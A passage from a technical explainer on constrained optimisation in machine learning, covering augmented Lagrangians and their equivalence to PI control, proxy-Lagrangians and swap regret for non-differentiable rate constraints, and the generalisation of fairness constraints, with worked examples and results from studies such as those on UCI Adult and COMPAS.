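Under plain ascent, at least one layer kept only about 2% of its connections. PI control left every layer close to the limit, using the same coefficient for all layers. Restarts did nearly as well here, but they require measuring exactly when the model satisfies a constraint, which is difficult with noisy data.

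### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy changes the function that the model player minimises. For an equality constraint h(θ) = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is

L_c(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λh(θ) + (c/2)h(θ)².

For an inequality g(θ) ≤ 0, the added terms are λg + (c/2)g² as long as λ + cg ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2c) otherwise. The second expression does not depend on θ, so the constraint stops affecting the model once it has enough slack. The updates are

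θ ← θ − α(∇g₀(θ) + max(0, λ + c g(θ)) ∇g(θ)),

λ ← (1 − η/c) λ + (η/c) max(0, λ + c g(θ)),

where the second line uses the new θ and η is at most c.

Besides damping oscillations, the quadratic term can make a solution reachable that plain gradient descent-ascent moves away from. In the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, the Lagrangian has a local maximum at the best feasible point, x ≈ 0.64, when λ is 0.75. Its curvature there is

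−cos x − λ sin x = −0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −1.25.

If λ stays at 0.75, a descent step of 0.1 increases any small error in x by 12.5%.

The quadratic term adds c times the squared slope of the constraint, or 0.64c, to the curvature, which becomes positive when c exceeds 1.25/0.64 ≈ 1.95. With c = 5, the curvature is 1.95, and the same descent step moves nearby points toward the solution, reducing a small error by 19.5%.

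Closing the duality gap requires a larger c. With c = 5 and λ = 0.75, the augmented Lagrangian is 0.8 at the solution but only 0.7 at x = π/2. The value at x = π/2 rises with c and passes 0.8 at c = 6.25. Above that, the solution is the global minimum and the duality gap falls from 0.4 to zero, without a mixture of models.

Recent work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the quadratic term to stabilise a network that produces a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same term to obtain guarantees for the final policy.

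### Why the two remedies coincide

PI control changes the multiplier's update, while the augmented Lagrangian changes the model's objective. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the two methods are closely related. For equality constraints, they produce exactly the same sequence of models if ω = c and the multipliers start at matching values.

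The proof takes one line. In the augmented method, the model player's gradient uses the effective multiplier mₜ = λₜ + c h(θₜ). Since λ rises by η h(θₜ) in each round,

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + η h(θₜ) + c (h(θₜ) − h(θₜ₋₁)).

This is the PI update with ω = c. Both methods give the model player the same gradients, so the result also holds if that player uses Adam or any other first-order method.

With inequalities, the sequences differ because the augmented method clips twice, once in the model's gradient and once in the multiplier's update. For this case, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove only that the two methods have the same fixed points and that, near any given fixed point, either both converge to it or neither does. This assumes that no constraint has both a zero multiplier and zero slack at that point. Their local speeds can differ, since the augmented method shrinks an unneeded multiplier by only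 a fraction η/c per round, which is 1% when η = 0.1 and c = 10.

The equivalence gives PI control guarantees it previously lacked. If ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, PI control converges to any strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions when it starts nearby, and it cannot settle at a regular point that is not a local solution. In the cosine problem, any ω above about 1.95 makes x ≈ 0.64 attracting. Above some finite ω, the oscillations near a solution disappear.

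The experiments in the paper are small. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien minimised x²/2 subject to eˣ = e, using gradient descent with momentum, and the two methods produced identical values of x. In a second test, they used a schedule from the augmented Lagrangian literature that doubled ω whenever a step failed to reduce the violation by at least 1%, unless the violation was already below 0.01. This schedule prevented the overshoot in x that occurred with a fixed ω.

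The equivalence holds only if the model takes a single first-order step per multiplier update. If it takes several, PI control keeps λ fixed after the first, so the remaining steps descend the ordinary Lagrangian. In the cosine problem, those steps lead away from the solution towards 0 or π/2. Optimisers that use second derivatives also break the equivalence, because the two objectives have different curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

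The theory therefore does not cover some successful uses of PI control. In a fairness experiment on census data, Sohrabi and colleagues updated the network's weights on every batch of 512 records but updated the multipliers only once per pass through the training set.

In *SPPID*, Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) extend the connection to a full PID rule for equality constraints in continuous time. The proportional part again produces the augmented Lagrangian. The derivative part slows movement in directions that change the constraint values. As its coefficient goes to infinity, the model moves only in directions that leave those values unchanged. They prove convergence for convex problems, but only local convergence for nonlinear equality constraints.

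### AL-CoLe and the last iterate

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) applies the augmented Lagrangian to the constrained learning problems of the previous section. It proves that the duality gap is zero if the multiplier player can also choose c. The approximation error ν then drops out of the bounds, and with enough data the loss gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable.

The zero-gap theorem requires continuous functions, a loss that is bounded below, a closed parameter set and a compactness condition. The compactness condition is that the parameters that nearly satisfy the constraints and have a low enough loss form a closed and bounded set. Many networks with unlimited weights fail this condition. If a network uses the common ReLU activation, max(0, input), a developer can double one layer's weights and biases and halve the next layer's weights without changing the output.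 Repeating this makes the weights arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the weights restores the condition.

Stronger assumptions guarantee that finite multipliers and a finite c achieve the zero gap. The functions must be twice differentiable, which ReLU networks are not. At the solution, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, and the Lagrangian must curve upwards in every direction that leaves those constraints unchanged. Large networks often violate this curvature condition because they have flat directions, along which neither the loss nor the constraints change. The local guarantees of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien depend on a similar condition.

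Another theorem covers the last iterate, so no averaging or random draw is necessary. As the multipliers approach their optimum, the models become feasible in the limit, and if the multipliers stay bounded, the models' loss also approaches the best feasible value. However, each round must produce a model close to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, with an error that shrinks to zero. The regret theorems require less, because they allow the best-response oracle a fixed error ρ.

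Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, again requiring predictions to stay nearly the same when only a protected attribute changed. With the ordinary Lagrangian, switching the recorded gender changed 7.6% of the last iterate's predictions. The augmented Lagrangian reduced this to 1.5%, with slightly better accuracy and much smoother multipliers. A random mixture of the ordinary method's iterates did about as well but required storing many models. The ordinary and augmented methods used the same hyperparameters, so tuning them separately might have narrowed the difference between their last iterates.

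### The price of damping

A larger c or ω is not always better, as in the xy game when the players alternate with steps of 0.1. The constraint is x = 0, so the augmented payoff is xy + (c/2)x².

| Coefficient c | Long-run change in distance per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none on average | circles forever |
| 1 | −5.1% | spirals inwards |
| 1.9 | −10% | approaches without circling |
| 5 | −2.0% | approaches without circling |
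| 10 | −1.0% | approaches without circling |
| 20 | +0.5% | diverges |

At c = 10, x quickly settles at −y/10, which is so close to zero that y shrinks by only 1% per step. At c = 20, the curvature is too great for a step of 0.1, and x jumps back and forth across zero. A smaller primal step would prevent this, but in a network the quadratic term adds curvature only in directions that change the constraint values. Because of this ill-conditioning, a step small enough for those directions is needlessly slow in the others.

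The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier at least removes the need for a very large penalty coefficient c. With a quadratic penalty and no multiplier, the x² problem gives x = c/(c + 2), so reaching x = 0.99 requires c = 198. Adding the correct multiplier gives x = 1 for any positive c.

The best coefficient depends on the curvature at a solution the developer has not yet found, so the developer has to tune it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest raising ω on a schedule like the one in their experiment. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large proportional coefficient and then searching over dual step sizes. Tuning may be harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested several settings of a PID rule on one such task and reports relatively stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings.

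Noise is another problem, because the proportional term reacts to every change in the measured violation. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is exactly at its limit of 1%. In batches of 100 answers, the measured rate varies by about one percentage point, and the difference between two successive batches by about 1.4 points. With η = 1 and ω = 18, the integral term typically moves the multiplier by 0.01 per batch, and the proportional term moves it by 0.25.

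Sohrabi and colleagues reduce the noise by applying the proportional term to a moving average of the violations. In their fairness experiment, the unsmoothed rule made the multipliers unstable. With heavy smoothing, PI control reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Both methods ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, so damping improved accuracy but not final fairness. Smoothing also delays the response to real changes, because the average covers roughly the last hundred measurements.

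Damping does not remove every cause of oscillation. In the codebases Baelde examined, the policy's update uses a learned estimate of the cost, while the multiplier's update uses the raw measurement. If the environment changes in a regular cycle, as web traffic does each day, the estimate lags behind the measurement, and the multiplier can lock into an oscillation at half the cycle's frequency. In Baelde's experiments, using one estimate for both updates suppressed this oscillation. A PID rule also stopped it in most cases, mainly because of the clipping at zero, but did not recover most of the lost reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates such disturbances from the cost signal and adjusts the multiplier to cancel them.

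For neural networks, the guarantees for practical training steps are only local. They hold once a run is near a solution, but they do not ensure that it gets there. In the cosine problem, for example, no choice of c or ω frees a run stuck at x = π/2, where the sine is flat.

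## Constraints that have no useful gradient

The constraint in the cosine problem is flat only at x = π/2, but a constraint that counts decisions is flat almost everywhere. If a hiring model accepts everyone who scores above zero, a tiny change in its parameters usually moves nobody's score across the threshold, so the acceptance rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a score does cross, the rate jumps and has no gradient at that point.

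Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call such requirements rate constraints. A rate constraint limits a weighted sum of the shares of positive and negative predictions on chosen sets of examples. The four-fifths rule is one, and others limit:

- coverage, the share of all cases that the model accepts, for instance when a shop can post catalogues to only 10% of its customers;
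- recall, the share of truly positive cases that the model accepts;
- churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one.

Coverage and churn don't depend on the correct answers, so developers can enforce limits on them with unlabelled data.

### Five applicants and a hinge bound

The usual remedy is to replace each yes-or-no decision with a function of the score f that has a useful gradient. A common choice is the hinge, max(0, 1 + f). It is at least 1 for everyone the model accepts and at least 0 for everyone else, so its average is never below the acceptance rate but can be far above it.

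Suppose five applicants have base scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A model adds its only parameter, b, to every score and accepts the applicants whose total is above zero. The loss is (1 − b)², and the model may accept at most 40% of the applicants.

| b | Accepted | True rate | Hinge average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
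| −1.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.25 |

The best feasible choice is b = 0, where the true rate equals the limit but the hinge average is three times the limit. If both players use the hinge, training ends at b = −1.5 with a multiplier of 12.5. The model then accepts one applicant instead of the permitted two, and its loss is 6.25 instead of 1.

If both players use the true rate, the model player's gradient comes only from the loss, so b stays at 1. The multiplier grows forever without any effect.

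A sigmoid, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, can err in the other direction. If every applicant scores 0.1, the model accepts all of them, but the sigmoid average is about 0.52, so a 60% limit on acceptances would appear to be met.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter and colleagues point out that only the model player needs a constraint function's gradient. The multiplier player's update uses the function's value, which a program can find by counting. They therefore keep the true constraint gᵢ for the multiplier player and give the model player a proxy g̃ᵢ that has a useful gradient and is never below gᵢ.

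In the example, suppose the model player gives a best response in every round and the dual step is 1. The multiplier rises by 0.2 per round while the model accepts three applicants. After 13 rounds the multiplier reaches 2.6, the model moves to b = 0, and the true violation is zero. Training stops at the best feasible choice, although the hinge average there is still 1.2. It stops exactly there because the hinge average has a kink at b = 0. In general, the model may keep moving back and forth across the limit.

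This simple version changes only one line of the ordinary training loop, but Cotter and colleagues have no guarantee for it. Their theorem covers a variant they call the proxy-Lagrangian, which also puts a weight λ₀ on the loss. The two payoffs are

model player, minimises: L_θ(θ, λ) = λ₀g₀(θ) + λ₁g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘg̃ₘ(θ),

multiplier player, maximises: L_λ(θ, λ) = λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ).

The weights λ₀, …, λₘ are non-negative and sum to 1, so the multipliers need no separate cap. Only the ratios between the weights affect the model player's choice, so an ordinary multiplier of 2.6 corresponds to λ₀ ≈ 0.28 and λ₁ ≈ 0.72. Weight on the loss adds nothing to the multiplier player's payoff, so that player's best reply is to put all the weight on the most violated constraint, or on the loss if every constraint has slack.

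### Why the game is no longer zero-sum

In the five-applicant example, moving b from 0 to −0.5 lowers the hinge average from 1.2 to 0.9, which reduces the model player's penalty. The model still accepts two applicants, so the multiplier player's payoff does not change.

When the players have different payoff functions, their regrets no longer share a term that cancels, so both can have low regret without being close to a Nash equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, even when each player has finitely many moves.

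Cotter and colleagues use a weaker equilibrium instead. It is a distribution over pairs (θ, λ), such as the pairs from all the rounds of training, that meets two conditions:

- the model player could not have gained much by using one fixed model throughout;
- the multiplier player could not have gained much by applying one swapping rule throughout.

The longer 2018 paper calls this a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. The players' choices can be correlated because each θ is paired with the λ from the same round.

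### Swap regret

A swapping rule has the form "whenever you put weight on i, put it on j instead", where j can depend on i. Swap regret is the most that the multiplier player could have gained per round from such a rule. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, considers only rules that move all the weight to a single j.

Two rounds with two constraints show why the difference matters:

| Round | All weight on | g₁ | g₂ | Multiplier player's payoff |
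|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the loss | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | constraint 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average payoff is 0.1. Any fixed choice would have earned zero, so the player has no external regret. But moving the weight from the loss to constraint 1 would have earned 0.2 more in round 1 without affecting round 2, so the swap regret is 0.1.

The final mixture draws each round's model with probability proportional to that round's λ₀. In this example it always uses the model from round 1, which violates constraint 1 by 0.2. External regret does not reflect this violation because the slack in round 2 offsets it. With only one constraint, low external regret would be enough, because the weight can move only between the loss and that constraint.

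### The algorithm

To keep swap regret low, the program stores a square table M with a row and a column for the loss and for each constraint. Column i lists where the weight on i should go, as shares that sum to 1. All the entries start out equal. Each round then has five steps:

1. Find weights λ that the table leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
2. Update the model, either with a best-response oracle or with a gradient step on L_θ.
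3. Count predictions to get the true constraint values, and record a value of zero for the loss.
4. Multiply the entry in row j, column i by exp(η · valueⱼ · λᵢ).
5. Rescale every column to sum to 1.

With one constraint, the weights start at 0.5 each. If the violation is 0.2 and η is 1, the constraint's row grows by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.105. After rescaling, the weight on the constraint is 0.525.

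Each column learns where its own share of the weight should have gone, and its regret measures the gain from the best single replacement. Because Mλ = λ, playing λ is the same as following the advice of all the columns at once. The swap regret is therefore the sum of the columns' regrets. With m constraints whose values never exceed B in size, the longer paper bounds it by

ε_λ = 2B √((m + 1) ln(m + 1) / T)

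after T rounds with an oracle. The model player's regret is then the oracle's error ρ.

A version that uses gradient steps instead of an oracle has a similar guarantee if the loss and the proxies are convex. The true constraints need not be convex or differentiable, so this version suits linear classifiers with rate constraints. For neural networks, the proof again needs an oracle. An oracle that could minimise counts directly would make proxies unnecessary, as in the reductions of Agarwal and colleagues.

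### Theorem 2 and its catch

Let ε_θ be the model player's external regret, ε_λ the multiplier player's swap regret, and λ̄₀ the average weight on the loss. For the mixture described above, Theorem 2 of Cotter and colleagues gives two bounds:

- The expected value of every true constraint function is at most ε_λ / λ̄₀.
- The expected loss is at most (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₀ above the loss of the best model that satisfies all the proxy constraints.

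The first bound comes from moving the weight on the loss to constraint i, which would raise the average payoff by the average of λ₀gᵢ. This gain is at most ε_λ. Dividing by λ̄₀ shows that the expected value of gᵢ under the mixture is at most ε_λ/λ̄₀.

The second bound uses the fact that putting all the weight on the loss earns exactly zero, so the average payoff is at least −ε_λ. The proxies are never below the true constraints, so the proxy terms in the model player's payoff also average at least −ε_λ. For a model that satisfies the proxies, those terms are zero or negative. Comparing the two cases leaves only the difference in loss plus the two regrets.

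The theorem compares the trained model's loss only with the losses of models that satisfy the stricter proxies. In the five-applicant example, the best such model has a loss of 6.25, so the theorem guarantees little more than a loss near 6.25, although training can reach 1. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the overall guarantee is no better than if both players had used the proxies. They expect better results in practice because more models satisfy the true constraints.

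The bounds also require λ̄₀ to stay well above zero. If some model satisfies every proxy with margin γ, and the loss has a range of at most B₀, then

λ̄₀ ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B₀).

Suppose there are four constraints, B = B₀ = 1, γ = 0.5 and the oracle is exact. After 20,000 rounds, ε_λ is 0.04, λ̄₀ is at least 0.31, and the bound on violations is 0.13. The zero-sum theorem gave a bound of 0.013 for the same margin and number of rounds, with a cap of 10. Here the bound takes two million rounds to reach 0.012.

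For some fairness requirements, no model satisfies the hinge proxies at all. Suppose two groups make up the population, and each must have an acceptance rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. Any model that treats the groups alike meets both requirements. The hinge version for group k is

g̃ₖ = 0.95P + Nₖ − 1,

where P is the average of max(0, 1 + f) over everyone and Nₖ is the average of max(0, 1 − f) over the group. For any score, the two hinges sum to at least 2. The average of the two proxies, weighted by group size, is therefore at least 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.9, so every model violates at least one of them by 0.9 or more. Theorem 2 then gives no bound on the loss and no lower limit on λ̄₀. The first bound still holds, but a developer can evaluate it only after training, from the observed λ̄₀.

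The linear program that shrinks a mixture to m + 1 models still works, because it uses only each saved model's measured loss and true rates. However, the proof that a Nash equilibrium with at most m + 1 models exists requires continuous constraint functions, so it does not cover constraints based on counts.

### The UCI Adult experiment

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on UCI Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 training and 16,281 test records. They trained linear models on 120 yes-or-no features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with one equal-opportunity constraint for each of four overlapping groups: women, men, Black people and white people. Among people who earned more than $50,000, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 95% of the overall rate.

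Each run lasted 5,000 steps and saved a model every 50, which gave 100 candidates. One version used hinge bounds for both players, while the other used them only as proxies for the model player. The table gives the test error and each group's rate as a percentage of the overall rate on the test data.

| Training | Models | Test error (%) | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
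| No constraints, last iterate | 1 | 14.2 | 89.5 | 102 | 81.6 | 101 |
| Hinge for both, equal mixture | 100 | 16.3 | 114 | 97.5 | 126 | 99.8 |
| Hinge for both, linear program | 3 | 15.5 | 106 | 99.0 | 111 | 101 |
| Proxies, weighted mixture | 100 | 14.4 | 94.1 | 101 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Proxies, linear program | 3 | 14.2 | 94.4 | 101 | 94.9 | 100 |

With proxies and the linear program, three models matched the unconstrained model's error. They met the 95% target for every group on the training data but narrowly missed it for women and Black people on the test data, a failure of generalisation.

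Using the hinge for both players met every target but overcorrected. Even after the linear program, the rate for Black high earners was 11% above the overall rate. The extra 1.3 points of error amount to about 210 more wrong predictions on the test set. The constraints for women and men have the same structure as those in the two-group example, so no model could have satisfied both with standard hinge bounds. The multiplier player would then have kept raising the multipliers after the true requirements were met.

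### Tests on seven datasets

The longer paper, which became a 2019 journal article by Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, repeated the comparison on seven datasets, four of them from Google. The models were linear classifiers, small neural networks and ensembles of lookup tables. The table shows results on six of the datasets for mixtures chosen by the linear program. Each cell gives the test error in per cent, then the largest test violation in percentage points. A negative violation means that every constraint was met with slack.

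| Dataset | No constraints | Hinge for both | Proxies, swap regret | Proxies, external regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4 / 1.5 | 9.5 / −0.3 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 9.5 / −0.2 |
| Adult | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.4 / 0.3 | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.3 / 0.6 |
| COMPAS | 31.1 / 10.8 | 36.8 / 2.8 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 31.5 / 1.5 |
| Matching business listings | 15.2 / 23.6 | 25.4 / 2.8 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 20.6 / 7.5 |
| Detecting map searches | 31.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 / 3.1 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
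| Filtering search results | 27.6 / 32.3 | 33.7 / −0.1 | 32.4 / 1.3 | 32.4 / 0.7 |

On Adult, the large advantage of proxies disappeared. One likely reason is that the linear program now used the true rates to choose among the hinge-trained models, whereas the first experiment had used the hinge throughout. Measuring the true rates when selecting models can thus offset some of the damage from training with the wrong constraint.

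On the training data, using proxies with external regret gave a lower error than using the hinge for both players on six of the seven datasets, with no larger violations. The test results are less clear. For business listings, where the constraints included a recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, proxies gave a much lower error but larger violations. Cotter and colleagues say it is inconclusive whether proxies give better solutions in practice.

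The experiments also showed little practical need for swap regret. The external-regret version usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher errors. The main exception was the map-search task, where swap regret did better on both measures.

The seventh task was to decide which search results to show, using a large training set with unreliable labels. The constraint required at least 67% accuracy on a further 1,814 examples that experts had carefully labeled. Unconstrained training missed this target by 3.2 points. Training only on the expert-labeled examples raised the error on the noisy test set from 35.4% to 39.3%. Proxies with swap regret and the linear program met the target with an error of 35.6%.

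For developers who want a single model, the paper recommends using the simple version with external regret, then choosing one of the saved models. The selection rule ranks every saved model by its loss and by its largest violation, scores each model by the worse of its two ranks, and picks the one with the lowest score. For example, a model that is third on loss and eighth on violation scores 8. With swap regret, the model chosen this way was never worse than the linear program's mixture on both test error and violation. The last iterate was worse than the chosen model on both measures in four of the seven experiments.

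### Choosing the form of the constraint

Two versions of a requirement can look equivalent but reward different behaviour. Suppose each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate. When the overall rate is 4%, a group's rate can be one percentage point higher. If the model raises the overall rate to 20%, the permitted gap grows to five points, so the model can loosen the constraint by producing more false positives. Cotter and colleagues found that a fixed allowance in percentage points usually works better. They also prefer to compare each group with the whole population rather than with another group, because constraints on small sets of examples are more likely to lead to overfitting or degenerate models.

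Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is a ratio of counts. To require a precision of at least 90%, a developer can write

0.9 × (share accepted) − (share correctly accepted) ≤ 0.

A small violation of this constraint can correspond to a large shortfall in precision. When the left-hand side is 0.01, precision is 88% if the model accepts half of all cases, but only 40% if it accepts 2% of them.

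### Later tools and exact reformulations

The proxy method remains available in current software. Gallego-Posada and colleagues include it in Cooper for constraints without useful gradients.

*Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025) considers three tasks: maximising recall at a fixed precision, maximising precision at a fixed recall, and maximising the F1 score. Most earlier methods for these tasks approximate the yes-or-no decisions with smooth functions. The paper instead rewrites the decisions in an exactly equivalent form that has non-zero gradients almost everywhere, so gradient-based constrained optimisation can work on the true metrics. Both players could then use the same constraint functions, which would make the game zero-sum again, though still non-convex.

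## Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

A model can overfit even when training constrains the exact metric, as the two missed test targets in the first census experiment showed. Training measures each constraint on a finite sample, and its value in the population may differ. Most constraints limit an average, which can hide failures on particular inputs. The population may also change after training.

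### Why the multipliers stop rising

A constraint's multiplier rises only while the model violates the constraint on the training data, and a large network can remove that violation by memorising the data. If it classifies every training example correctly, its error rates are zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds on those examples. The multiplier then stops rising, however much the error rates differ between groups on new data. Demographic parity is harder to satisfy this way, because correct predictions reproduce any difference in the groups' rates of positive labels.

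In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) also found that large networks overfit to fairness objectives, in both face recognition and medical diagnosis.

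*FIFA* requires a larger margin for small groups. The margin is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. Before any adjustment for groups, a class with one-sixteenth as many examples as another gets twice the margin. The method then adjusts for the size of each group and gives the smaller group within a class an extra margin, which the developer tunes. This keeps the decision boundary further from the groups with the fewest examples. Deng and colleagues combined the method with an existing fair-classification algorithm and report significantly better fairness on new data.

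### A rate measured on 100 people

Return to the hiring model that accepts 20% of group A. Under the four-fifths rule, it must accept at least 16% of group B. Suppose A's rate is known exactly and the data contain 100 people from B. If the true rate in B is p, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/100).

If a model's true acceptance rate is 15%, the rate measured on 100 people has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The model breaks a rule requiring a rate of at least 16%, but it has a 43% chance of accepting at least 16 of the 100 people and appearing to pass. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, the developer would have to require at least 23 acceptances. Measuring a rate near 16% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,200 people.

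Training makes the problem worse because it selects among models. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 4% chance of appearing to pass. But if 100 such models had independent measurement errors, the chance that at least one appeared to pass would be 98%. Training searches far more models than that, and the multipliers steer it towards those that appear to pass. A useful guarantee therefore has to bound the measurement error for every model in the class at once.

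### Near-PACC learnability

In ordinary learning theory, a model class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best loss with as high a probability as desired. Chamon and colleagues use a version for constrained problems. A class is near-PACC learnable, where the last C stands for "constrained", if there is a fixed ε₀ ≥ 0 and an algorithm with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, given enough samples, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a model θ for which

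|g₀(θ) − P\*| ≤ ε₀ + ε, and gᵢ(θ) ≤ ε for every i.

Here g₀ and gᵢ are the true population values, and P\* is the lowest loss of any feasible model. More data can shrink ε but not ε₀. If ε₀ can be zero, the class is PACC learnable. If ε₀ is as large as the range of the loss, every model satisfies the first condition, and the only remaining requirement is approximate feasibility.

For the dual method of Chamon and colleagues, ε₀ comes from the network's approximation error, as in their bound on the duality gap. Their theorem also limits the violation of constraint i to a sampling error ζᵢ(Nᵢ, δ), which can take the form

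ζ(N, δ) = B √((1 + log(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)) / N).

B is the range of the loss and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many examples the model class can label in every possible way. With B = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Examples N | Sampling error ζ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 |

For a constraint on a subgroup, Nᵢ counts only the members of that subgroup, so a large dataset can still give a poor guarantee for a minority. For a network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of examples, the bound is above 1 and therefore doesn't limit the error in a rate. The formula is more useful for showing that the error falls as 1/√N, apart from a logarithm.

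The bound on the optimal loss is (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ), where Δ is an upper bound on the sum of the multipliers, Mν is the approximation term and ζ is the largest sampling error. Strict constraints raise Δ and so magnify the effect of sampling on the loss. A richer network lowers ν but raises ζ. With little data, a simpler model and looser constraints may therefore both improve generalisation.

The feasibility guarantee covers only one of the models that minimise the Lagrangian, and the earlier counterexample with two constraints shows that even this guarantee can fail. The augmented Lagrangian of Boero and colleagues reduces ε₀ to zero under their smoothness and curvature conditions. Their bound on violations is still ζᵢ(Nᵢ, δ), because it depends on the sample size, which a better optimiser does not change.

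### When enforcing the sample's constraints picks the wrong model

Chamon and colleagues give an example in which requiring the constraints to hold exactly on the data almost surely leads to the wrong model, however large the dataset. The only two models are θ = (1, 1), with a loss of 1/16, and θ = (1, 0), with a loss of 1/8. Both satisfy the true constraints, θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1, so (1, 1) is the right choice because its loss is lower.

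In a sample, the constraints become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁,

where τ̄ is the average of random numbers drawn uniformly between −½ and ½. For (1, 1), the first constraint requires τ̄ ≤ 0 and the second requires τ̄ ≥ 0. The model is feasible only if τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The other model is always feasible, so the procedure picks it and doubles the loss.

Relaxing the constraints slightly solves this example. With 10,000 samples, τ̄ has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a tolerance of 0.01 almost always admits the right model. But in general, a tolerance may also admit models that violate the true constraints, and a tight estimate of the tolerance needed is rarely available. If the requirements are strict, the sample's constraints can also have no solution even though the true problem has one.

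*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* examines which model classes avoid a permanent error. It studies kernel methods, which build a function from similarities between inputs. The limit on the function's size grows with the number of samples n, for instance as n to the power ¼. As n grows, the class can approximate any function in a very large space, while the sampling error still shrinks to zero. With enough data, the method learns the optimal loss exactly.

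Finding a model that achieves this loss and satisfies the constraints is harder. The remaining error is at most the closure-realization gap if the minimisers found on samples approach those of the population, but this condition is difficult to check. The gap is zero if the dual function is differentiable at its maximum. In one of the paper's examples, the gap is 1/4 because two kinds of model minimise the Lagrangian equally well. A method that returns the wrong kind violates the constraint by 1/4 even with unlimited data.

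The paper also proves that no single sample size is enough for every data distribution. With an extra assumption about how easily functions of limited size approximate the optimum, it bounds the number of samples needed to learn the optimal loss. This bound grows roughly as ε⁻⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 16.

### Separate data for the multiplier player

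Developers usually choose settings such as the step size using a validation set kept separate from the training data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) choose the multipliers the same way. The model player lowers the loss and the weighted proxy constraints on the training set, while the multiplier player measures the true constraints on the validation set. Because the players use different data, the game is not zero-sum, and the theory relies on the proxy-Lagrangian and swap regret from the previous section.

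The validation set influences the model only through one weight for the loss and one for each of the m constraints. These weights are far fewer than a network's parameters, so there is less room to overfit the validation set. For the proof, the algorithm rounds the weights to a finite grid and passes them to an oracle that always returns the same model for the same weights. The training set alone then determines a finite list of candidate models, so the validation set is fresh data for all of them.

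With probability at least 1 − δ, each constraint's value on N validation examples differs from its population value by less than

B √((m ln(10B̃/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2N)).

B is the range of a constraint's value on a single example, B̃ bounds the size of all the losses and proxies, and ε is the tolerance that determines the grid. With four constraints, B = B̃ = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, the difference is at most 0.04, whether the model is a small linear classifier or a huge network. The bound is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, its constraint function divides by 0.01, so B and B̃ are about 100 and the bound rises to about 5, which is too large to be useful.

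The expected violation of the final mixture is at most this difference plus ε divided by the average weight on the loss. The bound on the loss still depends on the model's complexity, because the model player learns from the training set.

In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues replaced the oracle with gradient steps, which have no such guarantee. They compared the two-dataset game with a baseline in which both players used all the data. Each cell in the table shows the test error in per cent, then the largest test violation in percentage points, both averaged over 100 random splits.

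| Dataset and model | No constraints | One dataset | Two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2 / 30.0 | 17.3 / 2.2 | 19.9 / −0.8 |
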